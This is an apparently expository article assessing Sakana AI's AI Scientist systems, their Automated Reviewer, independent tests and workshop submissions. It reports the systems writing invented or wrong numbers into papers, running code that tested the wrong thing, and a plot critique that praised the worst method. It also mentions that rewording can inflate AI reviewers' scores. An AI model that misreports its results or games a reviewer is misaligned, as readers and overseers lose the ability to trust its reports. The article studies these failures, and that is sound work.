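An AI area chair is unlikely to correct mistakes that AI reviewers share. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes part of the same study, in which nine AI systems made the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of the submissions when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. After reading the AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews.

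### Is NeurIPS 2021 a fair yardstick?

The program graded ICLR papers, while the human figures come from NeurIPS papers, so the comparison is not exact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that no better data exist, because ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions and the 2021 NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but small differences between the program's figures and the human ones still aren't meaningful.

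The mismatch does the most damage to the F1 score, the one measure on which the team claims a clear win over people. F1 combines precision, the share of acceptances that are right, with recall, the share of deserving papers that get accepted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rises when a larger share of the papers deserve acceptance, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. That share was 27% in the NeurIPS experiment, 35% in the ICLR set for 2017–2024, and 44% in the ICLR set for 2025. A program that accepted every 2025 paper would get an F1 of 0.61, above the human score of 0.49. If a human committee made errors on the 2025 papers at the NeurIPS rates, its F1 would be about 0.57, which removes around 40% of the Automated Reviewer's lead. Much of the remaining lead reflects the Automated Reviewer's leniency, because F1 doesn't count correct rejections.

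The 2024 preprint called the Automated Reviewer's F1 score "superhuman". The supplement to the *Nature* paper is more cautious, saying that the difference between the two groups of papers could explain the result. After balancing the numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the team found no significant difference in accuracy between the Automated Reviewer and human reviewers. With several hundred papers on each side, a large gap is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

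The preprint also reports that the program's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score for the same paper, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with each other. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 is none.) The team took this to mean that the program agreed with the average reviewer more closely than reviewers agree with one another. The comparison favours the program, because an average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than any one reviewer's score. If pairs of reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, by the standard formula, so the program did slightly worse than a person would. All these correlations are very weak.

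### The contamination test

ICLR's decisions are public, so o4-mini might have learned some of them in training and recalled them during the test. To check for this data leakage, the team compared its balanced accuracy on older papers with its balanced accuracy on papers from 2025. The score fell from 0.69 (±0.04) to 0.66 (±0.03), a drop small enough that it could easily be chance.

Lu and colleagues concluded that contamination may exist but had at most a minimal effect, and the numbers support this. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the share of accepted papers, so the test can't isolate the effect of memory. But it rules out the possibility that the program's apparent skill came mostly from remembering the answers.

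### From human papers to AI-written ones

These validations all used conference submissions, which the team treated as human work, but the project mostly uses the program to grade AI-written papers. Those papers can have different faults. For example, the first system wrote fluent descriptions that did not match its code. A reviewer that has learned to associate good writing with good research could be too generous to such papers, and good agreement with ICLR's decisions does not show whether this happens. Beel and colleagues also examined the reviewer when they independently tested the first system in 2025.

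There is some evidence that the published version of the Automated Reviewer isn't simply more lenient on all papers. It accepts more of the human papers that ICLR rejected than the 2024 version did, but it seems to have given the first system's papers lower scores, according to the *Nature* supplement.

In the workshop experiment, the Automated Reviewer's normal prompt led it to rate all three AI-written submissions below the bar for a top conference, and the team's own researchers agreed. When the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, the program put one paper above the bar, the one the human reviewers favoured. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since picking one of the three papers at random would match the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

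### What other AI reviewers can do

Kim and colleagues argue that matching decisions is a limited test of a reviewer, because two reviews can reach the same verdict for completely different reasons. They asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms instead. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, marking whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had backed it up.

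The GPT-5.2 reviewer's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36.2% for the worst. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were roughly level with the best human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

But the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. The scientists found 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% of the human's. The models often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material across long papers, or made too much of minor issues. Pairs of AI reviews also overlapped on 21% of criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews. Kim and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

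These results probably overstate how well the Automated Reviewer performs. The models in the study were newer and, unlike the Automated Reviewer, could open the supplementary files, search the web and run code. One of them read the code submitted with a chemistry paper and reported that a key calculation crashed on certain inputs. The study also used only papers that a journal eventually published, so it provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers recognise bad ones.

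King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the stronger claim that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts, even though editors and authors had rated those human reviews as unusually good. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the study used ChatGPT as a judge, which may favour reviews by other AI models. The study also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth.

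Authors have mixed opinions of AI reviews. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers an AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey that Li describes, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones, but complained mainly of weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness in the AI reviews.

Finding errors is more relevant to The AI Scientist than writing helpful comments, but the results for it are worse. Hamroun planted one serious flaw in the method or statistics of each article, and the four models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. These rates are poor for papers whose authors can't be relied on to check their own work.

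AI reviewers are also easy to fool, as *Science News* reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that changes in wording alone could raise AI reviewers' scores by about one point out of 10, for both human-written and AI-generated papers. Even if The AI Scientist isn't trying to game its reviewer, a newer foundation model that writes more persuasively could earn a higher score for the same experiments.

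## An independent test of the first system in 2025

Most of the early praise for the template-based system came from people who had not run it. Joeran Beel of the University of Siegen, Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore and Moritz Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student at Siegen, installed it and tried it on a topic they knew well. They began the work while Beel was visiting Singapore in October 2024. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), they wrote that they knew of no earlier independent test that was both comprehensive and hands-on. *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a page by Kan's research group, WING, describes useful features but also weaknesses that needed "much handholding".

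### The set-up

The topic was green recommender systems, which means making the programs that suggest films or products use less energy. Baumgart wrote a template that predicts film ratings from MovieLens 100k, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings from one to five stars. It gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results:

predicted rating = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₙfₙ

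Here the u's are the user's numbers and the f's are the film's. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts these numbers in small steps to bring the predicted ratings closer to the known ones. The error measure, RMSE, is roughly the typical gap between predicted and real ratings, so lower is better.

The system also needs starting ideas. The researchers supplied two, neither of them new. One was to vary the size of the nudges during training, and the other was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel and others had proposed in 2024. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into a fixed number of parts and trains the model once for each part, holding that part out for testing. The e-fold version is meant to save energy by using fewer rounds. Running on GPT-4o, the system added ten ideas of its own and turned seven of the twelve into papers.

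The API fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. Beel and colleagues thought the preprint's figure of about $15 per paper was realistic, since these experiments were unusually simple. They also counted human labour, which the $15 excludes. Installing the system took 5 hours, writing the template took 15, and thinking of starting ideas and checking the output took about 10. Without the installation, this is around 3.5 hours per paper, but that average depends on seven papers sharing one template. Anyone who wanted a single paper would still have to write the template first. The 3.5 hours are human work, though Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, reported them as the time the AI needed.

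Beel and colleagues had expected to give the system only a prompt and considered the template a significant limit on its autonomy. The preprint states that the system needs a template, although its abstract describes the work as "fully automatic scientific discovery".

Another student at Siegen later repeated the test with the same topic, dataset and version of GPT-4o, and obtained five papers from eight attempts (Papoyan, 2025, *AI Scientist in Practice*).

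### Old ideas labelled as new

The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, but at least four were not: the two starting ideas, a hybrid form of matrix factorisation (the rating method in the template), and micro-batching (updating the model after each small group of examples).

Beel and colleagues blamed the system's reliance on keyword searches instead of a synthesis of the literature. The e-fold case suggests that its keyword searches were also poor. Its paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the several existing papers that use exactly that name, although they appear on Semantic Scholar, the search engine the system uses.

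The test contradicts the preprint most clearly on the novelty check. Lu and colleagues admitted that models overrate the novelty of their own ideas, but wrote that the literature search allows the system to "discard any idea that is too similar to existing literature". In this test the system discarded no ideas. It had rejected a few in Beel and colleagues' earlier trials, but GPT-4o had also passed 136 of its 154 ideas in the preprint. In the repeat test, the system labelled four of five ideas novel. Papoyan judged all five to be already known, though informally and without a systematic search of the literature.

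The topic may make the system look somewhat worse than it would on other topics. Researchers have studied this way of predicting ratings for many years, so a simple change to it is probably not new. Beel and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the ideas might be new to recommender systems, even if not to machine learning as a whole.

### Experiments that failed, and experiments that misled

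Five of the twelve experiments, or 42%, never ran successfully because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. This sounds damning, but the preprint's own results with GPT-4o were no better:

| | Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o runs | Beel and colleagues | Papoyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments attempted | 136 | 12 | 8 |
| Failed | 67 (49%) | 5 (42%) | 3 (38%) |
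| Finished papers | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| API cost per paper | about $20 | $6 | about €9 |

The preprint also states that the coding assistant fails to implement "a significant fraction" of the ideas, so the 42% failure rate confirms a limit the team had admitted. The figure is very rough, because with twelve attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The system did better than before at turning successful experiments into papers. All seven became papers, whereas GPT-4o had lost about a third of its successful experiments in the preprint, mostly to LaTeX errors.

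The experiments that ran are more worrying than those that crashed, because their errors can end up in a paper. In the e-fold experiment, the system planned to compare two, three, four and five folds, but its code kept the number at two throughout. The system also failed to rerun ordinary cross-validation for comparison. The results made e-fold cross-validation appear to perform better, which should be impossible because the method only tests a model with less computation and can't improve the model itself.

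Another paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient. Its evidence was a lower prediction error and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use went up. The system did not discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful, or why a change meant to save energy would improve accuracy.

Lu and colleagues had warned about incorrect code and unfair comparisons. Beel and colleagues found the same faults when they independently tested the system on a different topic, and concluded that the system cannot critically assess its own results. This is harsher than the preprint, where Lu and colleagues praised the system for improving its code in response to poor results in the dual-scale experiment.

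### How much the code changed

Beel and colleagues also measured how far the system departed from the template, which was 6,260 characters long. On average, the code grew by 529 characters, or 8%, in the first round of editing, and by 118, 83, 66 and 21 characters in the next four. Their abstract gives 8% as the average for every round, but their table shows that this applies only to the first. The average over all five rounds is under 3% per round. In four of the seven successful experiments, the length barely changed after the first round.

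According to the preprint, the system is free to explore any research direction, but judging by these numbers, it seems to have stayed close to the code it was given. The numbers are a crude measure of originality, though. The table gives the net change in length, so replacing a line with another of equal length counts as no change. Some good experiments also need little new code. Trying a different learning rate, for instance, can mean editing one number. The e-fold failure is stronger evidence of the problem, because there the missing edits ruined the experiment.

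### What was in the papers

The seven papers ran to six to eight pages and looked professional at first glance. Up close they were careless:

- The median paper cited five sources, and the range was two to nine. Only 5 of the 34 citations were from 2020 or later.
- Four papers had structural faults, such as missing or repeated figures, or the placeholder "Conclusions Here" where the conclusions should have been.
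- Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance results that did not match the experiments.
- None reported confidence intervals or significance tests.

The short bibliographies were to be expected, since Lu and colleagues had said that the system sometimes struggles to find the most relevant work. Papoyan's five papers were slightly worse, with a median of four citations and none from after 2019.

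The wrong numbers are harder to reconcile with the preprint. Lu and colleagues said there that instructing the system to report only observed results had stopped it from inventing results, though it still invented details such as the hardware used. The four papers that Beel and colleagues identified show that the instruction was not enough to make the numbers reliable. They do not show that the system made up whole experiments, because Beel and colleagues counted misreported settings and invented results together. The preprint gave no error rate for the numbers in its papers, so even a rough count from seven papers is useful.

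### The reviewer rejects almost everything

The GPT-4o version of the Automated Reviewer rejected all seven papers. One of its main criticisms was that they used a single small dataset, which was true but came from the template. It missed the repeated text, the unfinished sections and the flawed results.

Beel and colleagues also gave the program ten papers written by people, five that reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. The program rejected nine. The researchers report that these nine included four of the accepted papers, and that the one paper the program accepted was one that reviewers had rejected. Both statements can't be true, because there were five papers in each group. The program matched the reviewers' decisions on six of the ten papers if the first statement is correct, or four if the second is.

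This may not contradict the "near-human performance" claimed in the preprint's abstract. The team got its headline results from GPT-4o's scores, not its verdicts, which were too harsh. Beel and colleagues seem to have used the verdicts without adjustment. Ten papers are also too few to settle the question. The failure to notice a placeholder where the conclusions should have been is more informative, since a reviewer can see that without opening the code.

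### Their verdict, and how far it applies

Despite these findings, Beel and colleagues called the system a significant leap forward in research automation and described its faults as technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers. They estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a comparable paper, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. They thought many instructors who only skimmed the system's papers would struggle to tell them from student work.

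On quality, though, Beel and colleagues compared the system to "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline" and saw little practical value in such tools for the moment. Lu and colleagues had compared it to an early-stage researcher. The difference may come partly from the choice of papers. Lu and colleagues were describing one paper they had selected, written with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of their four models, while Beel and colleagues read everything that GPT-4o finished.

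The study covers one topic, one dataset, one template and one model. Its authors acknowledge all of these limits except the choice of model. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Papoyan's repeat makes a fluke less likely, but it shares nearly all of these limits, so it can't show that the results hold more widely. It is safer to generalise from the kinds of error, because misleading comparisons, faulty code, thin bibliographies and invented details also appear in the preprint, which used other templates and a wider range of models.

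Sakana AI does not seem to have replied publicly to the test itself, but it did respond to the related complaint that the system's papers fail to credit earlier work. According to the website of Beel's research group (ISG Siegen, 2025), Sakana AI argued that many of the missing citations were omissions that human authors also commonly make.

### Borrowed methods

Some researchers think the problem is worse than missing citations. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-generated research documents with existing papers and look for copied ideas. Ten of the documents were papers by The AI Scientist, and most of the rest were research proposals from another system.

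The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched an existing one point for point, and a 4 meant a significant part of it came from a few earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the high scores. They counted 24% of the documents as plagiarised, including three of the ten by The AI Scientist (two scored 5 and one scored 4). One case they discuss is *DualDiff*, the paper on splitting a network in two that Lu and colleagues had admired for its fresh approach.

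Plagiarism usually implies knowingly taking another person's work, and nothing here shows that the system did so. A model can reproduce a method from its training data without a record of its source. The result is much the same for a reader, because the paper presents an old method as new and does not credit the original researchers. The finding also supports Beel and colleagues on novelty, since human experts found close matches that the system's search had missed.

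The rate itself is less certain, because it is based on only ten papers and Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume that there was plagiarism to find. That instruction probably made the experts more thorough, but also more inclined to see plagiarism. People rarely read human-written papers with such suspicion, so a fair comparison would need experts to read them in the same way. A peer reviewer criticised the study for lacking a control group, and Pruthi and Gupta (2025) told the conference's chairs that they had responded by adding an analysis of human-written papers. ISG Siegen reports that one affected researcher, Byeongjun Park, found an AI-generated paper very similar to his own work, but not similar enough to count as plagiarism.

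Finding these faults took far more expertise than producing the papers did. Karin Verspoor, a dean at RMIT University in Australia, had warned soon after the system's release in August 2024 that checking large amounts of automatically generated research for errors could overwhelm scientists, and that peer review was arguably already broken. Lu and colleagues were also concerned about reviewers' workload and wanted authors to label substantially AI-generated papers. Beel and colleagues advised conferences not to accept fully AI-generated papers for the time being. They also proposed that such papers come with a complete log of prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. A reviewer with such a log could have seen that the e-fold experiment never used more than two folds.

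## The second system, 2025: writing its own code and searching over experiments

Beel and colleagues had found that the template-based system made few changes to its template, and the system's developers knew of similar limits. In their April 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues aimed to fix two faults.

The first system had two limitations. A person had to write a new template for each topic, and the experiments ran in a strictly linear order. Each change to the code built directly on the one before, so a poor early choice could stay in the code for every later experiment. The team found that the resulting research was often short-sighted.

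The template-free system writes its own starting code and replaces the linear sequence of experiments with a tree search. It tries several versions of an experiment in parallel, repairs or abandons the ones that fail, and builds on the ones that look best.

### Proposals before code

The second system starts from a theme, such as a workshop's call for papers, and writes a research proposal before any code exists. The proposal contains a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, and lists of experiments and risks. Sakana AI prompts the system for something like an exciting grant proposal that a university laboratory could afford to carry out.

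The second system can also search the literature earlier, while it drafts an idea, whereas the first searched Semantic Scholar only to check a finished one. The prompt requires at least one search before the system finalises a proposal. The results feed into further rounds of revision, so the system can improve an idea that closely matches existing work instead of just rejecting it. But the search engine is the same, a model still judges the novelty, and a single badly worded query meets the requirement. The change doesn't clearly fix the problem that Beel and colleagues found with e-fold cross-validation.

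The published prompt still calls for proposals that can start "from the provided codebase", although this version has none. The phrase is probably left over from the first system.

### Four stages

The experiment progress manager, part of the scaffold, takes each proposal through four stages. The table combines the stopping rules from the April 2025 report with the node budgets from the supplement to the *Nature* paper. A node is one experiment in the tree. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust by itself, such as the learning rate.

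| Stage | Purpose | Ends when | Nodes, workshop papers | Nodes, later model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version working | A basic prototype runs | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Find good training settings | Training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 | 16 or 20 |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The budget runs out | 12 | 16 |
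| 4. Ablation studies | Find out which parts of the method matter | The budget runs out | 12 | 16 |

Each workshop paper could therefore use up to 57 nodes, compared with at most five experiments in the first system. Many nodes are repairs of earlier ones, so the difference in real experiments is smaller. But in the *Nature* paper, the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to manuscripts produced with larger trees.

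In the third stage, if the experiments finish well before the time limit, the manager suggests making them more complex. This is a crude but sensible guard against toy experiments.

The supplement gives a different rule for leaving the second stage. The system moves on once its code beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose right after writing the proposal. This rule is riskier because the system chooses both the measures and the baseline, and a weak baseline is easier to beat.

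### The life of a node

For each node, a foundation model first writes a plan of a few sentences and a complete Python program to carry it out. For the first nodes, the prompt specifies a simple working baseline and leaves improvements for later.

The scaffold runs the program for up to an hour. If the program crashes, the scaffold saves the error message, marks the node as buggy and stops there. If the program finishes, it saves its results to data files, and the system writes a second program to plot them.

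The plots then go to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. The team used GPT-4o and prompted it to criticise the plots as a scientist would. It checks for problems such as unclear labels, missing legends and misleading displays. If it finds any, the scaffold marks the node as buggy and saves the comments for a later repair. A node that runs and passes this check is marked non-buggy.

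For each node, the scaffold stores the plan, both programs, any error, the running time, the results, the plots and the comments on them. A language model also comments on the experiment after each run. In the *Nature* version, this model is OpenAI's o3, which reviews the code.

"Non-buggy" means only that the program finished and GPT-4o flagged no problems in the plots. The program can still test the wrong thing. The label "buggy" is also broad, covering both a crash and a missing legend.

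The second system introduced this critique and uses it again when writing the paper. The scaffold takes a screenshot of each figure and sends it to the model with the caption and the sentences that mention the figure. The model checks that the three match and looks for figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

The rest of the writing process is simpler than in the first system, which filled in a template section by section through Aider. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 now writes the whole paper in one go and then revises it. Before the writing starts, a separate step draws the final figures from the saved data files, with an instruction not to invent data.

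### Choosing which node to extend

The search builds on AIDE, a program by Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues that combines tree search with code written by language models. AIDE had achieved the best results of its time on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the public code, also describes the system as built on AIDE.

AIDE gives each node a single score, such as accuracy on validation data, so it can rank them. A single number rarely captures how well a research project is going, so the team had a language model compare nodes based on their results, how training went and the quality of the plots. This suits open-ended research better, but it adds another judgement that can be wrong.

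The procedure is roughly as follows, with p standing for the chance of choosing a buggy node:

```
for each of the four stages:
    root = best node of the previous stage
           (stage 1 has none, so write several first attempts)

    until the stage's stopping rule applies:
        choose several parents, each in this way:
            with probability p:
                take a buggy node that is still worth repairing
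                write a child that fixes the recorded fault
            otherwise:
                take the non-buggy node the model rates best
                write a child that improves on it
        run all the children at the same time
        mark each child buggy or non-buggy

    best = the most promising leaf, as judged by a language model
    rerun best with new random seeds and combine the results
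```

A leaf is a node with no children. Once the model has chosen one, the next stage builds only on that node.

For the workshop papers, the team set p to 1.0, so the system prioritized repairs whenever there were any to make. In the later model comparison, p was 0.2, which leaves four choices in five for improving experiments that already work. The team also limited repeated repairs to three for the workshop papers and four later, which keeps the system from using its whole budget on one broken program. A guide to the software, hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, explains that the system abandons a branch if the model can't debug it.

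Four special kinds of node do more specific jobs:

- **Hyperparameter nodes** try new training settings in the second stage. The system keeps a list of past settings so that it doesn't repeat them.
- **Ablation nodes** remove or change one part of the method in the fourth stage, with a similar list.
- **Replication nodes** run the same experiment again with a different random seed.
- **Aggregation nodes** run no experiment. They collect the results of the replications and plot the mean and standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary.

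Replication addresses one of the clearest weaknesses of the dual-scale paper, whose main reported improvement was smaller than the apparent variation between runs. However, the system replicates results after it has chosen a winner. During the search, the prompt for finding problems includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because a later step handles it. This saves computing time, but a lucky run can make a weaker method score higher than a better one, and the search then builds on the weaker method. Replication can later show that the winner was lucky, but by then the search has stopped developing the better method.

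### One run from start to finish

Lu and colleagues published the tree from one real run in the *Nature* paper. The topic of that run was shortcuts, which are easy cues that let a neural network get the right answer for the wrong reason. Networks often learn such cues first, so the system proposed slowing down the learning of the features a network picks up fastest, so that it would have to use others.

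At the root node, the system tested this on a colour-biased version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If most sevens in the training data are green, for instance, a network can learn to recognise green instead of the shape of a seven. The system slowed learning on certain weights and checked whether the network relied less on colour.

The notes on the tree describe both research decisions and ordinary repairs. At one node, the system tuned the strength of the suppression, using early stopping, which ends training before the network starts to overfit. At another, it fixed a crash during training, made the shortcut more pronounced and added CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The shortcuts in CelebA come from real patterns in the data, such as the link between hair colour and gender.

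One of the more useful changes balanced the combinations of colour and digit in the training and test data, because some combinations could otherwise be missing. If the test data contain no red sevens, the experiment can't measure how the network handles them. A program with this fault might run without an error, so the system sometimes corrects the design of an experiment as well as its code.

The run then moved on to Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where a model can use the background as a shortcut. Among other changes, the system replaced unbalanced data splits with stratified sampling, which keeps the groups in proportion, and switched to a ResNet, a common image network, already trained on other pictures. It also fixed an error caused by putting image data into a table.

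In the final stage, the system ran ablations to test the parts of the method separately. It varied the length of the warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and how the penalty adapted during training, among other things.

These experiments are much more complete than the first system's. They move from a simple artificial dataset to two harder ones and then to ablations, as a person might plan them. But the system may not have chosen the datasets itself. The paper's data statement lists CelebA and Waterbirds as exceptions to the usual practice of downloading from Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets. Someone on the team probably stored them locally and described them in the prompt.

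The published tree also gives no results, so it can't show whether the method worked or whether the code tested it correctly.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

The design is good at catching faults that leave an obvious trace. A crash produces an error message, and a vision model can spot an unreadable plot. If a result depends on a lucky seed, the replications should give different results.

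The second system is much less likely to catch code that runs smoothly but tests the wrong thing. The first system's e-fold experiment, which never used more than two folds, would not have crashed here either, and its plots could have looked clear. Replication doesn't help, because every seed runs the same faulty code, and it can make a wrong result look more reliable by giving it a small standard deviation. The o3 code review might notice the fault, but it relies on another language model's judgment rather than a test.

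A second run, which Lu and colleagues document in the supplement, shows that the image critique can fail too. This run was also about colour shortcuts. The system proposed a penalty on networks that are sensitive to colour:

penalised loss = loss + λ × (∂loss/∂α)²

The loss is the network's error during training, α controls the colour of the image, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The term in brackets is how much the loss changes when the colour changes slightly. If a network doesn't use colour, that change is zero, and so is the penalty.

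In the third stage, the system compared three variants of the penalty with ordinary training. Its main measure was worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group of images it classifies worst. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, every method scored 100%, including ordinary training, so neither dataset could show a benefit from the penalty. A perfect score on Fashion-MNIST is also suspicious, since good networks normally get at least a few per cent of it wrong. The colours may have revealed the correct labels in the test images as well as the training images.

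Only CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, separated the methods:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2% | 80.9% | 10.3 points |
| Penalty, linear schedule | 91.7% | 81.5% | 10.2 points |
| Penalty, cosine schedule | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 points |
| Penalty, multi-scale | 86.7% | 71.1% | 15.6 points |

The multi-scale variant was the worst by a wide margin. Yet according to the image critique, it had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the others and a smaller gap, and the feedback summary praised its strengths. The critique was also inconsistent, since a comment on another plot mentioned a possible decline on CIFAR-10. The correct numbers were in the same record, but the system still chose the node as the best of the stage.

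Such mistakes can spread to the paper, because the step that writes it receives the vision-language model's descriptions of the figures. That step also receives the numerical results and could detect a conflict between the two, but it isn't prompted to check for one.

The linear schedule beat ordinary training by 0.6 points, but this may be due to chance. The summary gives one value per method and no standard deviation. The supplement includes only one of the ten ablations, in which overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44%, compared with around 90% in the previous stage. The experiment had evidently changed a great deal, so the ablation does little to explain why the earlier version performed as it did.

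Yamada and colleagues found an even more basic fault when they read the code for one of the papers the team sent to the workshop. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. None of the automatic checks had stopped the paper. The team acknowledges in a workshop abstract, *The AI Scientist-v2*, that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time.

### What people still supply

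A person still chooses the theme and sets the budget, including the number of nodes in each stage and the time limits. The team also used small trial runs to choose a foundation model for each task.

The system also needs some human help with data. The prompt lists ten example datasets on Hugging Face, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, satellite images, film reviews and maths problems, with the line of code that loads each one. The system can use others from the site, but Yamada and colleagues called the arrangement "somewhat ad-hoc" because not every dataset there loads in the standard way. A person has to download any data stored elsewhere and add instructions to the prompt.

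Some users doubted that the system had done away with templates. One of them, lovkush, raised the question in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* in the week the code came out. The prompts do contain fragments of code, such as the opening lines of the program and a fixed layout for saving results. But these fragments are the same for every topic and contain no experiment, so the claim that the system works without templates seems fair if "template" means what it did in the first system.

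Although the second system is more independent, lovkush quotes a note in the code repository saying that it "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", especially when a strong template is available. According to the note, the first version succeeds more often because it follows well-defined templates, while the second explores more broadly and fails more. lovkush says the note appeared in neither the original announcement nor the technical report.

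### Time and cost

The second system takes from several hours to about 15 hours to produce a paper. Yamada and colleagues gave 15 hours as the maximum because that was their time limit, while the *Nature* paper says "over 15 h". The first system needed about 12 hours on eight chips for a run of about 50 ideas, so the second spends far more time on each paper. Running nodes in parallel shortens the experiments, which would take more than two days if all 57 nodes of a workshop paper used their full hour one after another.

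SourcePulse estimates that the experiment phase costs around $15 to $20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. hoangyell gives the same range and adds a few dollars for ideas and about $5 for writing, for a total of roughly $25. These figures are based on the original choice of models. The system also needs Nvidia graphics chips.

The $25 total is the price of one attempt, so it is not comparable with the first system's $15 per paper, which included failed ideas. If one run in three produced a usable paper, for example, each usable paper would cost about $75, and someone would have to read all three.

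## Three AI-written papers sent to human reviewers in 2025

For the template-free system's best-known test, people read many of its drafts, and early in 2025 the team chose three to send to ICBINB, the ICLR workshop on negative results. One got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. Sakana AI knew of no earlier paper written entirely by AI that had passed the same review as human work.

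The reviewers didn't know which papers were written by AI, so their scores are a fair measure of how the paper looked to them. But they didn't know how many drafts the team had rejected, and probably didn't know that the experiment's data had a serious flaw.

### The rules of the experiment

The reviewers were the subjects of the study, so it needed ethics approval. UBC's behavioural research ethics board approved it under protocol H24-02652, and ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers also consented. The team and the organisers agreed on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, who handled 43 papers in total. The team did not submit to any other venue.

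Before they started, the reviewers learned that a few submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing possibly AI-generated papers. Yamada and colleagues also write that the reviewers heard about the experiment only afterwards, which contradicts the rest of their account. The warning may have made reviewers more suspicious than usual, but it applied to the human papers too, so the comparison is still fair. The opt-out is a bigger concern, because it may have removed the reviewers most sceptical of AI-generated research.

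Everyone involved agreed in advance that the team would withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the scores, and that none would appear on OpenReview, the public site that hosts ICLR's submissions and reviews. The team did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for disclosing and judging AI-generated work.

Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never wrote a meta-review or made a formal decision on the successful paper. Sakana AI used "passing peer review" to mean that the paper's average score was above the average acceptance threshold, and it acknowledged that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. This caveat is small, because the paper ranked in the top 45% at a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions, and Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought they would very likely have accepted it. Sakana AI overstated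 the result, though, by calling the paper a "publication" in the title of its announcement, since the workshop did not publish it.

### Does a workshop on failures make it easier?

Sakana AI chose ICBINB because the workshop had a broader theme than most. The company expected some people to object that a workshop on negative results accepts failed discoveries. It argued that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes, and that negative results deserve a place to be published.

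That is a good defence of the workshop, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A system that can report a failure instead of an improvement doesn't have to find a method that works. It only needs a plausible idea and a clear account of why the idea didn't work.

A trustworthy negative result is also harder to produce than it looks. If a method doesn't help, the idea may be bad or the code may be wrong. Readers often can't tell which from the paper, so they depend heavily on the experiment being correct.

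### How people chose the papers

In April 2025, Yamada and colleagues reported that the system had generated roughly 40 ideas. About half were on core machine learning. The rest came after the team changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as finance, agriculture and public health. The team picked three ideas, ran the whole system several times on each with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each.

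The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a much larger number of ideas. Lu and colleagues count 25 on core machine learning and 136 on applications:

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
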